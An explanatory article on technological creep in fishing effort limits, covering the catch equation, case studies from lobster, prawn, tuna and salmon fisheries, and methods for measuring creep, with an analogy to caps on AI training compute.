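# Technological creep in fishing effort limits, and what it implies for caps on AI compute

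## How effort limits and compute caps work

Technological creep, which many fisheries scientists call effort creep, is the gradual rise in the share of a fish stock that one unit of fishing effort takes, as boats, gear, electronics and the skill of crews improve. It is mainly a problem for regulators who limit what goes into fishing, such as the number of vessels or their days at sea, because a fixed limit then allows more pressure on the fish every year. Proposals to cap the computation that companies use to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) would also limit an input whose yield improves with technique, and in AI it improves much faster. Fishery regulators have faced the problem for decades, and some wrote corrections for it into their rules.

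### Limits on inputs and limits on catch

Without limits, a fishery tends to grow until the average boat makes little or no profit, and by then the stock is often badly depleted. Regulators can limit either the inputs to fishing or its output. *Input and output controls*, Pope's chapter in a guidebook from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, defines input controls as restrictions on how intensively fishers use their gear. These may cover the number and size of vessels, the time each vessel may fish, or the product of the two. In less mechanised fisheries, the regulator may just count traps or people. An output control, or catch quota, limits the catch, usually as a total tonnage for the whole fishery over a year.

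Economists tend to favour catch quotas over effort limits because an owner with a fixed tonnage gains by catching it cheaply, while an owner with a fixed number of fishing days gains by catching as much as possible each day. In *Effort rights-based management*, Squires, Maunder and colleagues (2016) accept this argument but find the choice much less clear once the costs of monitoring, enforcement and stock research are included.

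Ease of monitoring is one reason regulators chose to limit inputs. People on the dock can see whether a boat is in harbour but not how many fish its crew threw back, and many quotas in practice limit landings rather than catch. Squires and colleagues say effort is sometimes easier and cheaper to monitor, because officials can count vessels and track them electronically, while a quota might require observers on board. In the squid fishery around the Falkland Islands, boats transfer their catch to other ships at sea, which is hard to police, and this helped persuade regulators to choose effort limits. The Faroe Islands tried catch quotas in 1994, but some fleets misreported their catch and the industry turned against the system. Two years later, the islands switched to limits on days at sea.

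The advantage is limited. Pope warns that dockside checks are often not enough for either kind of control, since inspectors checking effort may also need to know which gear a boat used and where. Satellite tracking can show that a vessel was on the fishing grounds but not whether its nets were in the water, so regulators usually limit days at sea rather than days of actual fishing.

Mixed catches are another reason to limit effort rather than catch. A trawl on the seabed may bring up several species at once, each with its own quota. When the quota for one runs out, the boats carry on fishing for the others and discard the fish they may no longer land. A limit on days doesn't create this incentive to discard. It also spares the regulator from setting a separate quota for every stock, which can be a lot of work because sampling a small stock properly takes about as much effort as sampling a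 big one. Pope thinks that single-species quotas may be virtually unworkable in the species-rich bottom fisheries of the tropics. But under an effort limit, a fleet can use all its days to fish for whichever species fetches the best price, and Squires and colleagues note that both kinds of control get harder as the number of species grows.

### The catch equation

The remaining reason for choosing inputs, and the weakness that comes with it, both follow from a short equation that fisheries scientists use to relate catch to effort:

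C = qEB

C is the catch, E is effort (say, days at sea), and B is the biomass of the stock, meaning the total weight of the fish available to the fleet. The remaining term, q, is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. Multiplying q by E gives fishing mortality, F = qE, the share of the stock that the whole fleet takes. (Stock assessments usually express F as an instantaneous rate. Squires and colleagues treat it as a simple yearly share for the purpose of illustration, and the examples below do the same.)

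Suppose a fleet spends 10,000 days at sea a year fishing a stock of 100,000 tonnes, and each day removes 0.002% of the stock. Fishing mortality (F) is then 0.00002 × 10,000, or 20%, and the catch is 20,000 tonnes.

If a run of poor spawning years halves the stock, the same 10,000 days bring in 10,000 tonnes, which is still 20% of the stock, while a fixed quota of 20,000 tonnes would take 40%. An effort limit therefore adjusts the catch to the stock without anyone having to measure the stock, whereas a regulator who sets a catch quota has to estimate the stock's size often. A bad estimate can lead to severe overfishing. In an example of Pope's, a regulator wants to let the fleet catch half of the stock but believes the stock is twice its true size, so the quota allows the fleet to catch all of it.

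For a target F, the right catch quota is F × B and the right effort limit is F ÷ q, so a regulator who limits effort has to know q. Squires and colleagues conclude that effort limits work better where q is steady and the stock is hard to estimate, as with short-lived animals such as squid, and that catch quotas work better where q is more uncertain than the size of the stock.

Technological creep is a steady upward drift in q. If q rises by 3% a year in the example, it grows by a factor of 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34, over ten years. The 3% is only illustrative, and estimates for real fleets vary considerably. The limit is still 10,000 days and everyone has complied with it, but F has risen from 20% to about 27%. To hold F at 20%, the regulator would have had to cut the limit to about 7,440 days by the tenth year and keep cutting it after that.

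### Nominal and effective effort

Nominal effort is fishing effort measured in the units of the regulation, such as days, traps or sets of the net. It can combine several inputs. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, for instance, multiplies a fleet's total engine power by its days at sea and by the proportion of its vessels that are active. A fleet with 50,000 kilowatts of engine power, 150 days at sea and 80% of its vessels active would have a nominal effort of 6 million kilowatt-days.

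Effective effort is nominal effort multiplied by fishing power, which is how much a vessel or fleet catches relative to a standard vessel under the same conditions. Deng Palomares, a fisheries scientist at the Sea Around Us project, said in a University of British Columbia release that a fleet of 10 boats has the fishing power of 20 one generation later. Nominal effort in this example stays at 10 boats.

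Rising fishing power and rising catchability (q) are two ways of recording the same change. An analyst can leave effort in nominal units and let q rise, or hold q fixed and let effective effort rise. Adjusting both q and effort for the same improvement would count it twice.

The amount of creep also depends on the unit of effort. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) describes a vessel that learns to set its gear more often in a day. Its catchability rises if effort is measured in days but not if it is measured in sets, because the extra sets already count as extra effort. A finer unit therefore captures some of the creep, though it usually requires more monitoring, and no practical unit captures all of it. Squires and colleagues count the skipper's skill among the inputs that regulators can neither measure nor limit.

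### Why catch per day misleads

It is common to hear creep described as each day at sea yielding more fish every year. Often each day yields less. What rises is the *share* of the stock that a day takes, and the stock may be shrinking in the meantime. Dividing both sides of the catch equation by effort gives catch per unit of effort, or CPUE:

CPUE = C ÷ E = qB

Rising catchability increases CPUE and a shrinking stock reduces it, so the observed figure is the net result. The table shows the fleet from the earlier example, still fishing 10,000 days a year, as q rises by 3% and the stock falls by 5% annually.

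| Year | Share of stock taken per day (q) | Stock (B), tonnes | Share taken per year (F) | Catch per day (CPUE), tonnes | Total catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00200% | 100,000 | 20.0% | 2.00 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 0.00232% | 77,400 | 23.2% | 1.79 | 17,900 |
| 10 | 0.00269% | 59,900 | 26.9% | 1.61 | 16,100 |

If the fleet's efficiency rises by 3% a year while the stock falls by 5%, CPUE drops by about 2% a year (1.03 × 0.95 = 0.979). After a decade, skippers can truthfully report catching a fifth less fish per day at sea, even though each day removes a share of the stock a third larger than before. A regulator who took the falling catch rate as a sign that the fleet was becoming less effective would be wrong, and one who used it to measure the stock would see a decline of 20% when the true figure is 40%. Had the stock fallen by 3% a year instead, CPUE would have stayed almost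 flat and the decline would not have shown up in it.

Better traps hid much of the decline in lobsters along the Norwegian coast. For *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) interviewed people about which traps fishers had used since 1928, then fished with the four main types themselves. The oldest design caught an average of 0.22 lobsters per trap and the newest 0.88. The experiment was small, with 157 lobsters from 326 hauls, but the difference between the two older and the two newer designs was statistically significant. The fishery's uncorrected catch per unit effort fell by 81% between 1928 and 2019. After correcting for the traps and other influences, such as the depletion of lobsters over a season, the researchers put the decline at 92%. The correction for traps makes a larger difference after 1980,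 when fishers were switching to traps with a second chamber, from which fewer lobsters escape. Over that period, the catch index rises by 8% without a correction for trap type and falls by 57% with one. Kleiven and colleagues consider their estimate of creep conservative because the fishery also spread into deeper and more northern waters, a shift for which they had only anecdotal information. Their estimate also leaves out satellite navigation, echo-sounders and engine power.

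Worldwide, fishing technology has also improved while catch rates have fallen. Bell and colleagues (2017), cited by Hoyle, report that the global fleet caught fewer tonnes per watt-day of effort in 2012 than in 1950, because the gains in efficiency did not make up for the loss of fish. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that nominal CPUE has fallen since 1950, while fishing capacity and effort more than doubled everywhere except in the most industrialised regions.

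Technological creep also affects catch quotas. Where scientists have no independent survey, they often estimate the stock from catch per unit effort (CPUE). If they don't correct for creep, the stock looks healthier than it is and the quota comes out too high.

Catch rates can also stay high for reasons other than creep. Some fish gather in dense schools, and boats can keep finding the remaining schools long after the total has dropped, even without new equipment. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. Hoyle distinguishes it from creep because it comes from how the fish and the fleet behave as the stock thins out, not from better technique, although the two can occur together. The simple form of the catch equation fails for schooling species, and Pope considers them clearly unsuited to input controls.

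### Caps on computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Developers first train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go. They then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. A compute cap could apply to either stage. A cap on training is a total, in FLOP, because training ends, while a cap on inference is a rate, in FLOP per second, because inference continues for as long as people use the model. A US executive order of October 2023 used both units to set thresholds for reporting to the government, not ceilings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the order as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and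 computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Chips, like fishing boats, are physical objects that officials can count and track. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computation easier to limit than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so they expect that thresholds in FLOP would have to change over time. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by multiplying the amount of computation by an efficiency factor, A, which is 1 in a base year and rises as methods improve. When A reaches 2, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model as capable as one that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Running a model also has an efficiency factor, which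 may grow at a different pace.

The two cases match algebraically. Computation corresponds to E, the quantity the regulator counts and limits, and A corresponds to q, which the limit leaves free to rise. Under a fixed number of days at sea, fishing mortality can grow in proportion to q, just as effective compute can grow in proportion to A under a fixed number of FLOP. Holding fishing mortality or effective compute steady would require lowering the limit as fast as the efficiency term rises. The following sections discuss how far the parallel holds outside the algebra.

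## Why a unit of fishing effort catches more each year

A boat's daily catch depends on how long its gear is in the water, how many fish are within reach, and how many of those it brings aboard. Catchability rises because owners and crews keep finding ways to increase one or another of these. Some improvements come from new equipment, some from practice, and some from outside the boat.

### Where the gains come from

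Better navigation lets boats return to places where they have caught fish before. Since the late 1970s, satellite positioning has allowed longliners, which set a line with thousands of baited hooks, to find undersea mountains where catch rates can be higher. Trawlers, which drag a net, often along the seabed, can use an exact position to work between reefs they used to avoid for fear of snagging the net.

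Equipment for finding fish has developed over about the same period. According to Hoyle, Japanese longliners began using echo-sounders in the early 1960s and multi-directional sonar in the mid-1980s. Satellite images of sea temperature, available since the 1970s, help skippers choose promising water before they get there. Governments paid for much of this oceanographic research and publish some of the results for free, so an inspector who listed every device on a boat would still miss part of the gain.

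Communication lets boats search together. Hoyle cites a 1961 estimate that better radio doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (boats that encircle a school with a net and close the net underneath) during the 1950s. Skippers can now also watch their competitors. Large ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, satellites pick up the signals, and public websites display them, though some fishing boats switch their transmitters off.

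Changes in materials and methods affect how many of the fish near the gear are caught, and they can raise the catch of one species while lowering that of another. Longliners replaced wire and thick twisted line with nylon monofilament, which is harder for tuna to see, and adopted stainless-steel hooks, which break less often. They also changed their bait and set their hooks deeper. One analysis estimated that deeper hooks raised the catchability of bigeye tuna by 39% between 1950 and 1990 but barely changed that of yellowfin. Changes of bait may have doubled the catchability of bigeye and halved that of yellowfin, although these estimates are very uncertain.

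A stronger engine lets a trawler tow a bigger net and sweep more seabed in a day, and stronger winches bring the gear back sooner. In British Columbia, after cheap petrol engines arrived following the First World War, one person could run a salmon boat that had needed two under sail and oar. According to *The B.C. Salmon Fishery* (Hayward, 1981), the men who had rowed then borrowed money, bought boats and went fishing themselves.

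Crews gain skill with time on the fishing grounds, and freezers and transfers of fish at sea have let them spend more time there. But skill can also decline. When fish prices fell in the early 1990s, owners of Japanese longliners replaced their crews with cheaper and reportedly less skilled ones, because owners want profit rather than catch. Creep is also offset when equipment wears out and when fish that escape a hook learn to avoid the next one, as they may do. Lines and traps also tend to catch the boldest fish first, which leaves a warier stock.

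Fleet turnover also raises catchability, because new boats usually arrive with the latest equipment and boats with poor catch rates are more likely to leave. Hoyle estimated that turnover among Japanese longliners in the western Pacific between 1980 and 1998 typically added about 0.7% a year to catchability for bigeye and slightly more for yellowfin. This estimate excludes improvements owners made to boats they already had.

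### Learning to use a plotter

A GPS receiver gives a boat's position, and a plotter shows it on a chart where the skipper can mark good catches, snags and safe routes for the net. Robins, Wang and Die, in *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power*, measured the effect of the two devices on trawlers catching tiger prawns in northern Australia. In 1988, 8% of the boats had GPS. By 1992, 99% had it, and nearly all of those also had a plotter.

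The researchers used catch records from those five years, when boats with and without the devices often fished the same region in the same month. They used a statistical model to adjust for prawn abundance, boat length and net size, and attributed part of the remaining difference in catch to the devices. The gains below are relative to a boat with neither device.

| Equipment and experience | Gain in fishing power |
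|---|---|
| GPS only | 4% |
| GPS and plotter, skipper's first year with a plotter | 7% |
| GPS and plotter, second year | 9% |
| GPS and plotter, third year or later | 12% |

About five percentage points of the 12% came after the plotter was installed. Part of this came from practice and part from better charts, as skippers added their own marks each season and copied those of others. Robins and colleagues report that most plotter records eventually spread through the whole fleet, and that owners and skippers thought few secret grounds remained. Many fishers also believed that plotters had narrowed the gap between novices and experienced skippers.

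Skippers take several years to get the full benefit of a new device, so a device that arrives suddenly can look like steady creep in the catch data. The average gain across the fleet was 9.6% in 1992, when almost every boat had both devices, and the researchers expected it to reach about 12% once every skipper had three years' experience. A regulator who checked only for equipment would have concluded in 1992 that the gains had ended.

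The 12% could be wrong in either direction. Boats without GPS could follow boats that had it, which would narrow the measured difference, so Robins and colleagues think their figure is probably too low. Most of the skippers and owners they interviewed put the gain between 10% and 40%. But anyone with three years' plotter experience by 1992 must have been among the early users. If these were already better skippers, some of the gain attributed to the plotter would be due to their skill, which the model did not measure separately. A 12% gain was equivalent to adding 15 boats to a fleet of 126.

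### Buoys that report fish

Tuna gather under floating objects, so purse seiners release rafts with satellite buoys attached and come back to them later. Around 2012, French boats in the Indian Ocean switched to buoys with a built-in echosounder, which shows the crew from a distance whether fish are underneath. Wain, Guéry and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency*, matched the fleet's logbooks to the tracks of its buoys for 2010 to 2017 to work out, for each set of the net, whether the boat had been receiving echosounder data from that raft.

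Sets on a boat's own echosounder buoys caught 2 to 2.5 tonnes more, or about 10%, than sets on objects the boat had not been tracking. Crews using the echosounder chose to make fewer sets on schools of less than about 25 tonnes and more on larger ones. It did not make a set more likely to succeed, as between 6% and 10% of sets came up essentially empty in most years with or without it. The full gain appeared only from 2012. The researchers think crews may have spent the earlier years learning to read the signals, although the buoys were also improving during that time.

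The effect on the whole fleet was smaller, because boats still made many sets on objects they had come across by chance. Wain and colleagues estimate that echosounders raised the French catch from floating objects by 1.7% to 4.0%, depending on the year. But the share of these sets made on objects that boats were tracking rose from about 25–30% in the early years to about half by 2017. The estimate also leaves out the time that crews saved by not visiting empty rafts.

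### Creep without a rule, and substitution because of one

The French buoys would have been worth buying under almost any rules. The extra tuna from a single set sold for about $2,200 to $2,800, while a buoy cost $1,000 to $1,500 and lasted three or four sets. Fishers adopt this kind of technology to earn more or spend less, and they do so even in fisheries with no effort limit. A law can stop this creep by banning technical change, as in the Dutch herring fisheries, which Hoyle says saw almost no innovation for more than 300 years because of such a ban.

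Input substitution is different because the rule itself causes it. An owner barred from having a second boat has more reason to buy a bigger one, and if boat size is limited too, the money may go into nets or crew. A regulator usually sees both effects together in the catch data. Separating them requires asking what owners would have bought without the limit.

When the government changed what it limited in British Columbia's salmon fishery, boat owners changed their investments in response. From the 1969 season, Canada required a licence for each salmon boat and issued no new licences, but it did not limit the size of replacement boats until June 1970. By then, owners had replaced 186 tons of retired boats with 596 tons of new ones.

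From then on, a larger boat needed a licence for its extra tonnage. Owners responded by buying the licences of several small boats and combining them to cover one large boat, a practice known as pyramiding. This did not increase the total licensed tonnage, but it moved some of it from small boats to seiners, the most productive boats in the fishery. The fleet also included gillnetters, which hang nets that catch salmon by the gills, and trollers, which pull lures through the water. Hayward's figures show how the fleet changed.

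| Type of boat | 1968 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seine | 397 | 514 | +29% |
| Gillnet | 3,760 | 2,832 | −25% |
| Troll | 2,349 | 2,030 | −14% |
| All three | 6,506 | 5,376 | −17% |

The boats that remained were also larger on average, and more of them carried a second type of gear. The market value of the fleet rose from $73.8 million to $273 million, partly because that figure includes the licences, which had become scarce and expensive. Hayward cites an estimate that real capital (boats and equipment) grew by 49%, and thinks it may be too low. With 17% fewer boats, that is about 80% more capital per boat.

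The licence limit did not cause all of this. The economists Pearse and Wilen found that capital in the fishery grew by 5.7% a year before the limit and 3.7% a year afterwards. The limit therefore seems to have slowed investment, though they stress that the fleet kept adding capital it did not need. After 1969, investment could no longer go into additional boats, only into better boats or the price of a licence. Hayward argues that this price added to the pressure to upgrade, because owners who had borrowed to buy tonnage needed large catches to repay their loans, and their competitors then had to match their equipment.

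Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, tested whether owners could make up for limited tonnage with other inputs. Dupont estimated how an owner's use of an unrestricted input changes when the permitted tonnage changes. A negative figure means the two are substitutes, so a tighter limit leads the owner to use more of the other input. Earlier studies had measured substitution as if owners could freely choose every input, which isn't true of a fleet under input limits.

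For seiners in the 1982 season, the figure for gear was −0.43, meaning that 1% less tonnage went with about 0.4% more gear. The figure for labour was close to zero, and fuel use fell along with tonnage. Trollers resembled seiners in using gear and labour as substitutes. Dupont found no such substitution on gillnetters or on boats that used both gillnets and trolling lines, and there the tonnage limit appears to have worked as intended. But seiners took 38% of the fish, although they made up only 8% of the fleet. The evidence for seiners is thin, because it comes from 21 boats and the result for gear is significant only at the 10% level.

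Dupont's *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries* (1989) compares substitution with two other sources of waste in the same season: too many boats and the wrong mix of boats. It concludes that substitution was the least important of the three and that regulators had concentrated on the wrong problem. In Dupont's model, the fleet lost $38.7 million. Removing about 1,000 surplus boats would have turned this loss into a profit of $14.1 million, and letting the remaining boats choose their own tonnage would have raised the profit to $35.5 million. A fleet made up only of seiners would have earned $69.4 million.

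These estimates measure wasted money rather than pressure on the salmon. The government also limited the total catch each year, so a better-equipped fleet mostly spent more competing for the same fish. Where an effort limit is a stock's only protection, the same substitution would increase the catch.

### What the rule counts

In British Columbia, a limit on the number of boats did not restrict their size, and a limit on tonnage did not restrict their gear. Limits on fishing time or activity also leave other inputs unrestricted. The table shows whether some of the improvements described above raise the catch per unit, and so count as creep, under each of three limits.

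| Improvement | Limit on boats | Limit on fishing days | Limit on sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezers that allow more fishing days a year | Creep | No creep | No creep |
| Faster hauling that allows more sets a day | Creep | Creep | No creep |
| Echosounder data that steers crews to larger schools | Creep | Creep | Creep |

The echosounder buoys may have two of these effects at once. A limit on sets would not have prevented the 10% gain per set that Wain and colleagues measured. By saving search time, the buoys may also allow more sets in a day. If they allowed 10% more sets (an illustrative figure), the gain per day would be 21%.

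A finer unit can also leave new gaps. An owner can use a larger net if a rule counts sets, or better bait if it counts hooks. In tuna fishing, even the boat has become a poor unit, because buoys, supply vessels and other boats that share their data do much of the searching. Regulators in the Indian Ocean also limit the number of active buoys per vessel. A 2019 resolution set the limit at 300, and a later one lowered it to 250 from January 2026 and 225 from January 2028. But the electronics inside each buoy can continue to improve under this limit.

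### Why gains multiply

Hoyle considers it reasonable to assume that separate improvements generally multiply, because they act on different steps of the same process. If better navigation gives a trawler 10% more time on good ground and a better net catches 10% more per hour, the better net also fishes during the extra hours, so the catch rises by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). That is close to the 20% from adding the two gains, but the difference grows with more improvements. Ten improvements of 10% each would multiply the catch by 2.6, compared with 2 if the gains were added.

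When two devices do the same job, their combined gain is less than the product of their separate gains. A skipper who already knows from a buoy where the fish are gains less from a better sonar. Hoyle expects fishing methods that rely heavily on technology to keep improving faster, partly because they have more separate parts to improve. This fits tuna fishing, where catchability has risen faster for purse seiners, which use buoys, bird-detecting radar, sonar and fast winches, than for longliners.

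### Why retiring boats removes less than it seems

Regulators often respond to excess fishing by paying owners to leave or by letting licences lapse. The boats that leave usually have below-average fishing power, because an owner with poor catches has the most reason to accept an offer. Cutting the fleet by 20% therefore usually cuts its fishing power by less than 20%.

Based on Dupont's shares for 1982, the average seiner in the salmon fleet caught about seven times as much as the average boat of the other types. The number of boats fell 17% between 1968 and 1977, but if the same ratio held in those years, the fleet's fishing power fell only about 5%, because small boats left while the number of seiners grew. This estimate is crude because government allocations affected how much each type caught, and it ignores any improvement within each type.

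Buying back licences also doesn't necessarily remove boats. Under a 1996 plan, Canada spent C$80 million to retire salmon licences but left the vessels with their owners (Muse 1999, *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries*). The plan let an owner combine several of the remaining licences.

The boats that stay also keep improving. In the Australian prawn fishery, the number of fishing days fell by 39% between 1988 and 1993 as the government reduced the fleet. If the remaining boats had gained the full 12% from GPS and plotters, effective effort would have fallen by only about 32%. Any other improvements would have made the fall smaller still, as would the departure of weaker boats, which were probably the ones that left.

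## How the yearly increase is measured, and how large it is

Catch per unit of effort (CPUE) depends on both catchability and the size of the stock, so catch records alone cannot separate the two. In the earlier example, CPUE fell by about 2% a year because 3% creep partly offset a 5% decline in the stock. Constant catchability and a stock decline of about 2% a year would have produced the same catch records, no matter how many years they covered. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires information from outside the catch records.

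Hoyle reports that longliners' effort in the Indian Ocean, counted in hooks, has fallen by about 25% since 2000, while their catch has fallen by about 60% for yellowfin tuna and 70% for bigeye. Catch per hook is down by about 47% for yellowfin and 60% for bigeye. If catchability did not change, the stocks fell by the same percentages. If catchability rose by 1.5% a year for 23 years, each hook became about 41% more effective, and the stocks fell by 62% and 72%.

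The size of the catch sometimes rules out one explanation for a change in catch rates. Longline catch rates for tuna dropped steeply in every ocean during the 1950s, but the boats had caught too few fish to reduce the stocks by that much. Catchability probably fell, perhaps because the fish that were easiest to hook were caught first. Usually, though, an analyst needs more than total catch and effort to measure creep.

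### Comparing boats that fish the same stock

Two boats that fish the same area in the same month are fishing the same stock, so B cancels out when an analyst compares their catch rates. With records from many boats, the comparison takes the form of a regression:

log(CPUE) = year effect + equipment effects + other influences

The year effect covers whatever raised or lowered every boat's catch in a given year, mainly the size of the stock. The equipment effects measure how much more a boat with a certain device caught than a boat without it. Robins and colleagues used this approach to estimate the gains from GPS and plotters in northern Australia.

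The method requires reliable dates for equipment changes across the whole fleet that analysts can match to the logbooks. Few fleets except the most closely supervised keep such records. The method also requires some boats to lack the device. If every boat adopts it at once, the gain becomes part of the year effect and looks like an increase in fish. Almost every boat in the Australian fleet had GPS by 1992, so a study that began in 1993 would have had almost no boats without GPS to use as a comparison.

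Equipment records also tend to leave out minor items and any information that reaches a boat from outside. If the recorded devices add 1% a year to catchability, and free satellite maps that every skipper can use add another 1%, the regression would find only the first 1%. Hoyle concludes that, for this reason, most methods give estimates that are too low.

In an experiment, such as the comparison of lobster traps by Kleiven and colleagues, the results do not depend on who bought which device and when. The newer traps caught more lobsters and larger ones, averaging 277 mm in length against 255 mm for the older traps, so catchability did not increase equally across the whole stock. But an experiment measures only the changes that researchers choose to test, and this one tested only traps.

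Correcting for only some influences can make an estimate worse. Adjusting the lobster catch rate for the fishing season and area, but not for the traps, reduced the estimated decline from 81% to 70%, further from the 92% found when the traps were also included.

### Following individual boats

Where nobody recorded the equipment, analysts can put each boat's name or call sign into the regression, which then estimates how that boat's catch rate compares with the others'. They run the regression with and without these identifiers, and the difference between the two stock trends is the gain from better boats replacing worse ones. This method requires only logbooks that identify the boat. Hoyle used it to estimate the gain of about 0.7% a year from turnover among Japanese longliners.

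The method treats a boat as equally effective throughout its life, so it misses new equipment on old boats and anything the skipper learns. Hoyle thinks turnover probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement in longlining, especially in recent years. The method also ignores wear on boats, which can cause an error in the opposite direction. A fleet that switches from one species to another can appear to gain or lose fishing power when only its target has changed.

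Gaps in the records can also lower the estimate. A later analysis of Japanese longliners in the western Pacific covered 1952 to 2010 but included boat effects only from 1976, because earlier records lacked boat identifiers. It put the gain from turnover at 0.38% a year for bigeye and 0.98% for yellowfin, averaged over all 58 years. Since all of the measured gain came from the last 34 years, Hoyle recalculated the rates for that period as 0.65% and 1.68%. The original averages were therefore about two-fifths too low. For southern bluefin tuna, however, adding boat identifiers to the analysis of Japanese catches did not change the trend.

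### Using a separate measure of the stock

In a research survey, scientists fish with the same gear and methods every year, so their catchability should stay constant and their catch rate should follow the stock. If commercial catch rates hold steady while the survey's catch rate falls by 3% a year, commercial catchability is rising by about 3% a year. This figure includes every source of improvement, even those that nobody recorded. Hoyle considers comparison with such a baseline the best method currently available.

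Both series fluctuate a lot from year to year, which makes the comparison difficult. If the survey's figure for a single year is typically off by 20%, comparing only the first and last years of a decade would give a typical error of nearly 3 percentage points in the annual rate, about as large as the creep itself. Over 40 years, the error would shrink to about 0.7 points. Using the years in between helps, but a short comparison is still unlikely to distinguish 1% creep from 3%. Surveys are also expensive, and most tuna fisheries have none.

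Without a survey, analysts can compare one kind of fishing with another, but this measures only how much faster one improved than the other. Kolody (2018), which Hoyle reviews, found that the catchability of Indian Ocean purse seiners rose relative to that of longliners by 1.25% a year for yellowfin and 4.1% a year for bigeye. If the longliners were also improving, the purse seiners' total creep was higher. The rates differ even though they use the same measure of purse seine effort, so a fleet that catches several species has no single rate of creep.

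The baseline also has to be independent of the catch rates being tested. Tidd and colleagues (2023) estimated that purse seiners fishing around floating objects in the Indian Ocean became 3.6% more efficient each year between 1992 and 2019. They measured output as the share of the stock that the boats caught, using stock sizes from official assessments. But the skipjack assessment relies heavily on purse seine catch rates. If creep made the skipjack stock look larger than it was, the boats' share would look too small, and the estimate would miss some of their improvement. Hoyle therefore thinks the 3.6% figure is probably too low.

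Genetics may eventually provide a better baseline for tuna. In close-kin mark-recapture, scientists take DNA from caught fish and look for close relatives, such as a parent and its offspring. The rarer these pairs are, the larger the estimated adult population. Hoyle expects southern bluefin to be the first tuna for which scientists can compare longline catch rates with these estimates, though building a long enough series will take years.

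### Asking people who know the boats

When records are missing, researchers can ask people who worked on or studied the boats what changed. In 1995, Whitelaw and Baron reported what Australian observers on Japanese longliners had told them about developments since the 1970s, including changes in hooks, bait throwers and cooperation between boats.

A reliable percentage is much harder to get this way. Skippers' and owners' estimates in the Australian GPS study mostly ranged from 10% to 40%. Experts can credit a device with gains that came from practice, or forget improvements that arrived gradually, so their estimates may be too high or too low. A 2012 workshop on purse seiners, described by Hoyle, listed more than a dozen improvements, including better sonar, faster nets and higher crow's nests. One participant noted that the timing of these changes was poorly documented and that their combined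 effect might be impossible to measure.

### Estimates across many fisheries

Three reviews and models are the usual sources for a general rate of creep. Eigaard and colleagues (2014) averaged results from a range of studies and got 3.2% a year. Palomares and Pauly (2019) collected 51 estimates, most of them between 2% and 4%. Hoyle summarises both. These averages carry over errors from the underlying studies, and researchers may be more likely to study a fishery where something obvious has changed.

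Galbraith, Carozza and Bianchi (2017), in *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends*, built a model of the world's industrial fisheries and looked for the rate of technological progress that would reproduce the catch of the twentieth century. The model divides the ocean into cells, and water temperature and plankton growth determine how fast the fish in each cell grow. Fishing is unregulated, so boats enter a cell when fishing there is profitable and leave when it isn't. The researchers changed one factor at a time. Historical changes in fish prices or fishing costs alone did not produce the long rise in catches, but raising catchability, which represents technological progress in the model, did. They tried increases of 2%, 5% and 8% a year, and 5% came closest to the actual rise in catches between 1950 and 1996.

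Galbraith and colleagues tested only three rates, too few to distinguish 4% from 6%. They acknowledge that their model leaves out regulation and the higher cost of fishing far from port, so the 5% may include growth with other causes. Their simulated fleet is smaller than the best estimate of the real one before 1970, although the historical figures are uncertain. The simulated stocks also keep falling quickly after 1990, when the real decline slowed, perhaps because management had improved.

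*A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, published in 2024, gives a much lower figure for industrial fishing than the earlier estimate of 5% a year by Galbraith and colleagues. It calculates the growth in CPUE that changes in the stock do not explain, separately for each country and type of gear. The average is 3.5% a year, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for artisanal ones, which are mostly small-scale. Over 50 years, growth of 1.4% a year doubles an industrial fleet's catchability, while 5% a year multiplies it by more than 11.

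The 5% and 1.4% estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. Hoyle points out that some of the 5% reflects efficient fishing methods replacing less efficient ones, not improvement within a method. The database treats each type of gear separately, so the 1.4% should exclude much of that shift. A regulator who limits the days of a single trawler fleet would therefore want the 1.4% figure. But it is based on incomplete records. The compilers found data on how much of the fleet was active for only a quarter of the world's countries and assumed that 72% was active in the rest, so unrecorded changes in activity could raise or lower the estimate of creep.

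### Why longer studies find slower creep

Palomares and Pauly also noticed that studies covering longer periods tend to report lower annual rates. They fitted a formula to the pattern:

r = 13.8 × Y^(−0.511)

Here r is the creep in percent a year and Y is the length of the study in years. Because the exponent is close to −½, the formula gives about half the annual rate for a study four times as long. The table applies the formula to four periods and compares the total gain with the gain from a constant 3.2% a year, the average that Eigaard and colleagues found.

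| Length of study | Annual rate from the formula | Total rise in catchability from the formula | Total rise at a constant 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.3% | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 20 years | 3.0% | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 50 years | 1.9% | 2.5-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 100 years | 1.3% | 3.7-fold | 23-fold |

The choice of column makes little difference to a regulator over a decade or two, but over a century the results differ by a factor of six. The researchers' own summary, a University of British Columbia release, doesn't quite match the formula. It gives an average increase of 2% a year, and in its example ten boats have the fishing power of 40 after two generations. At 2% a year, that implies a generation of 35 years. Over the same 70 years, the formula gives about 1.6% a year, which would make the ten boats equivalent to about 30.

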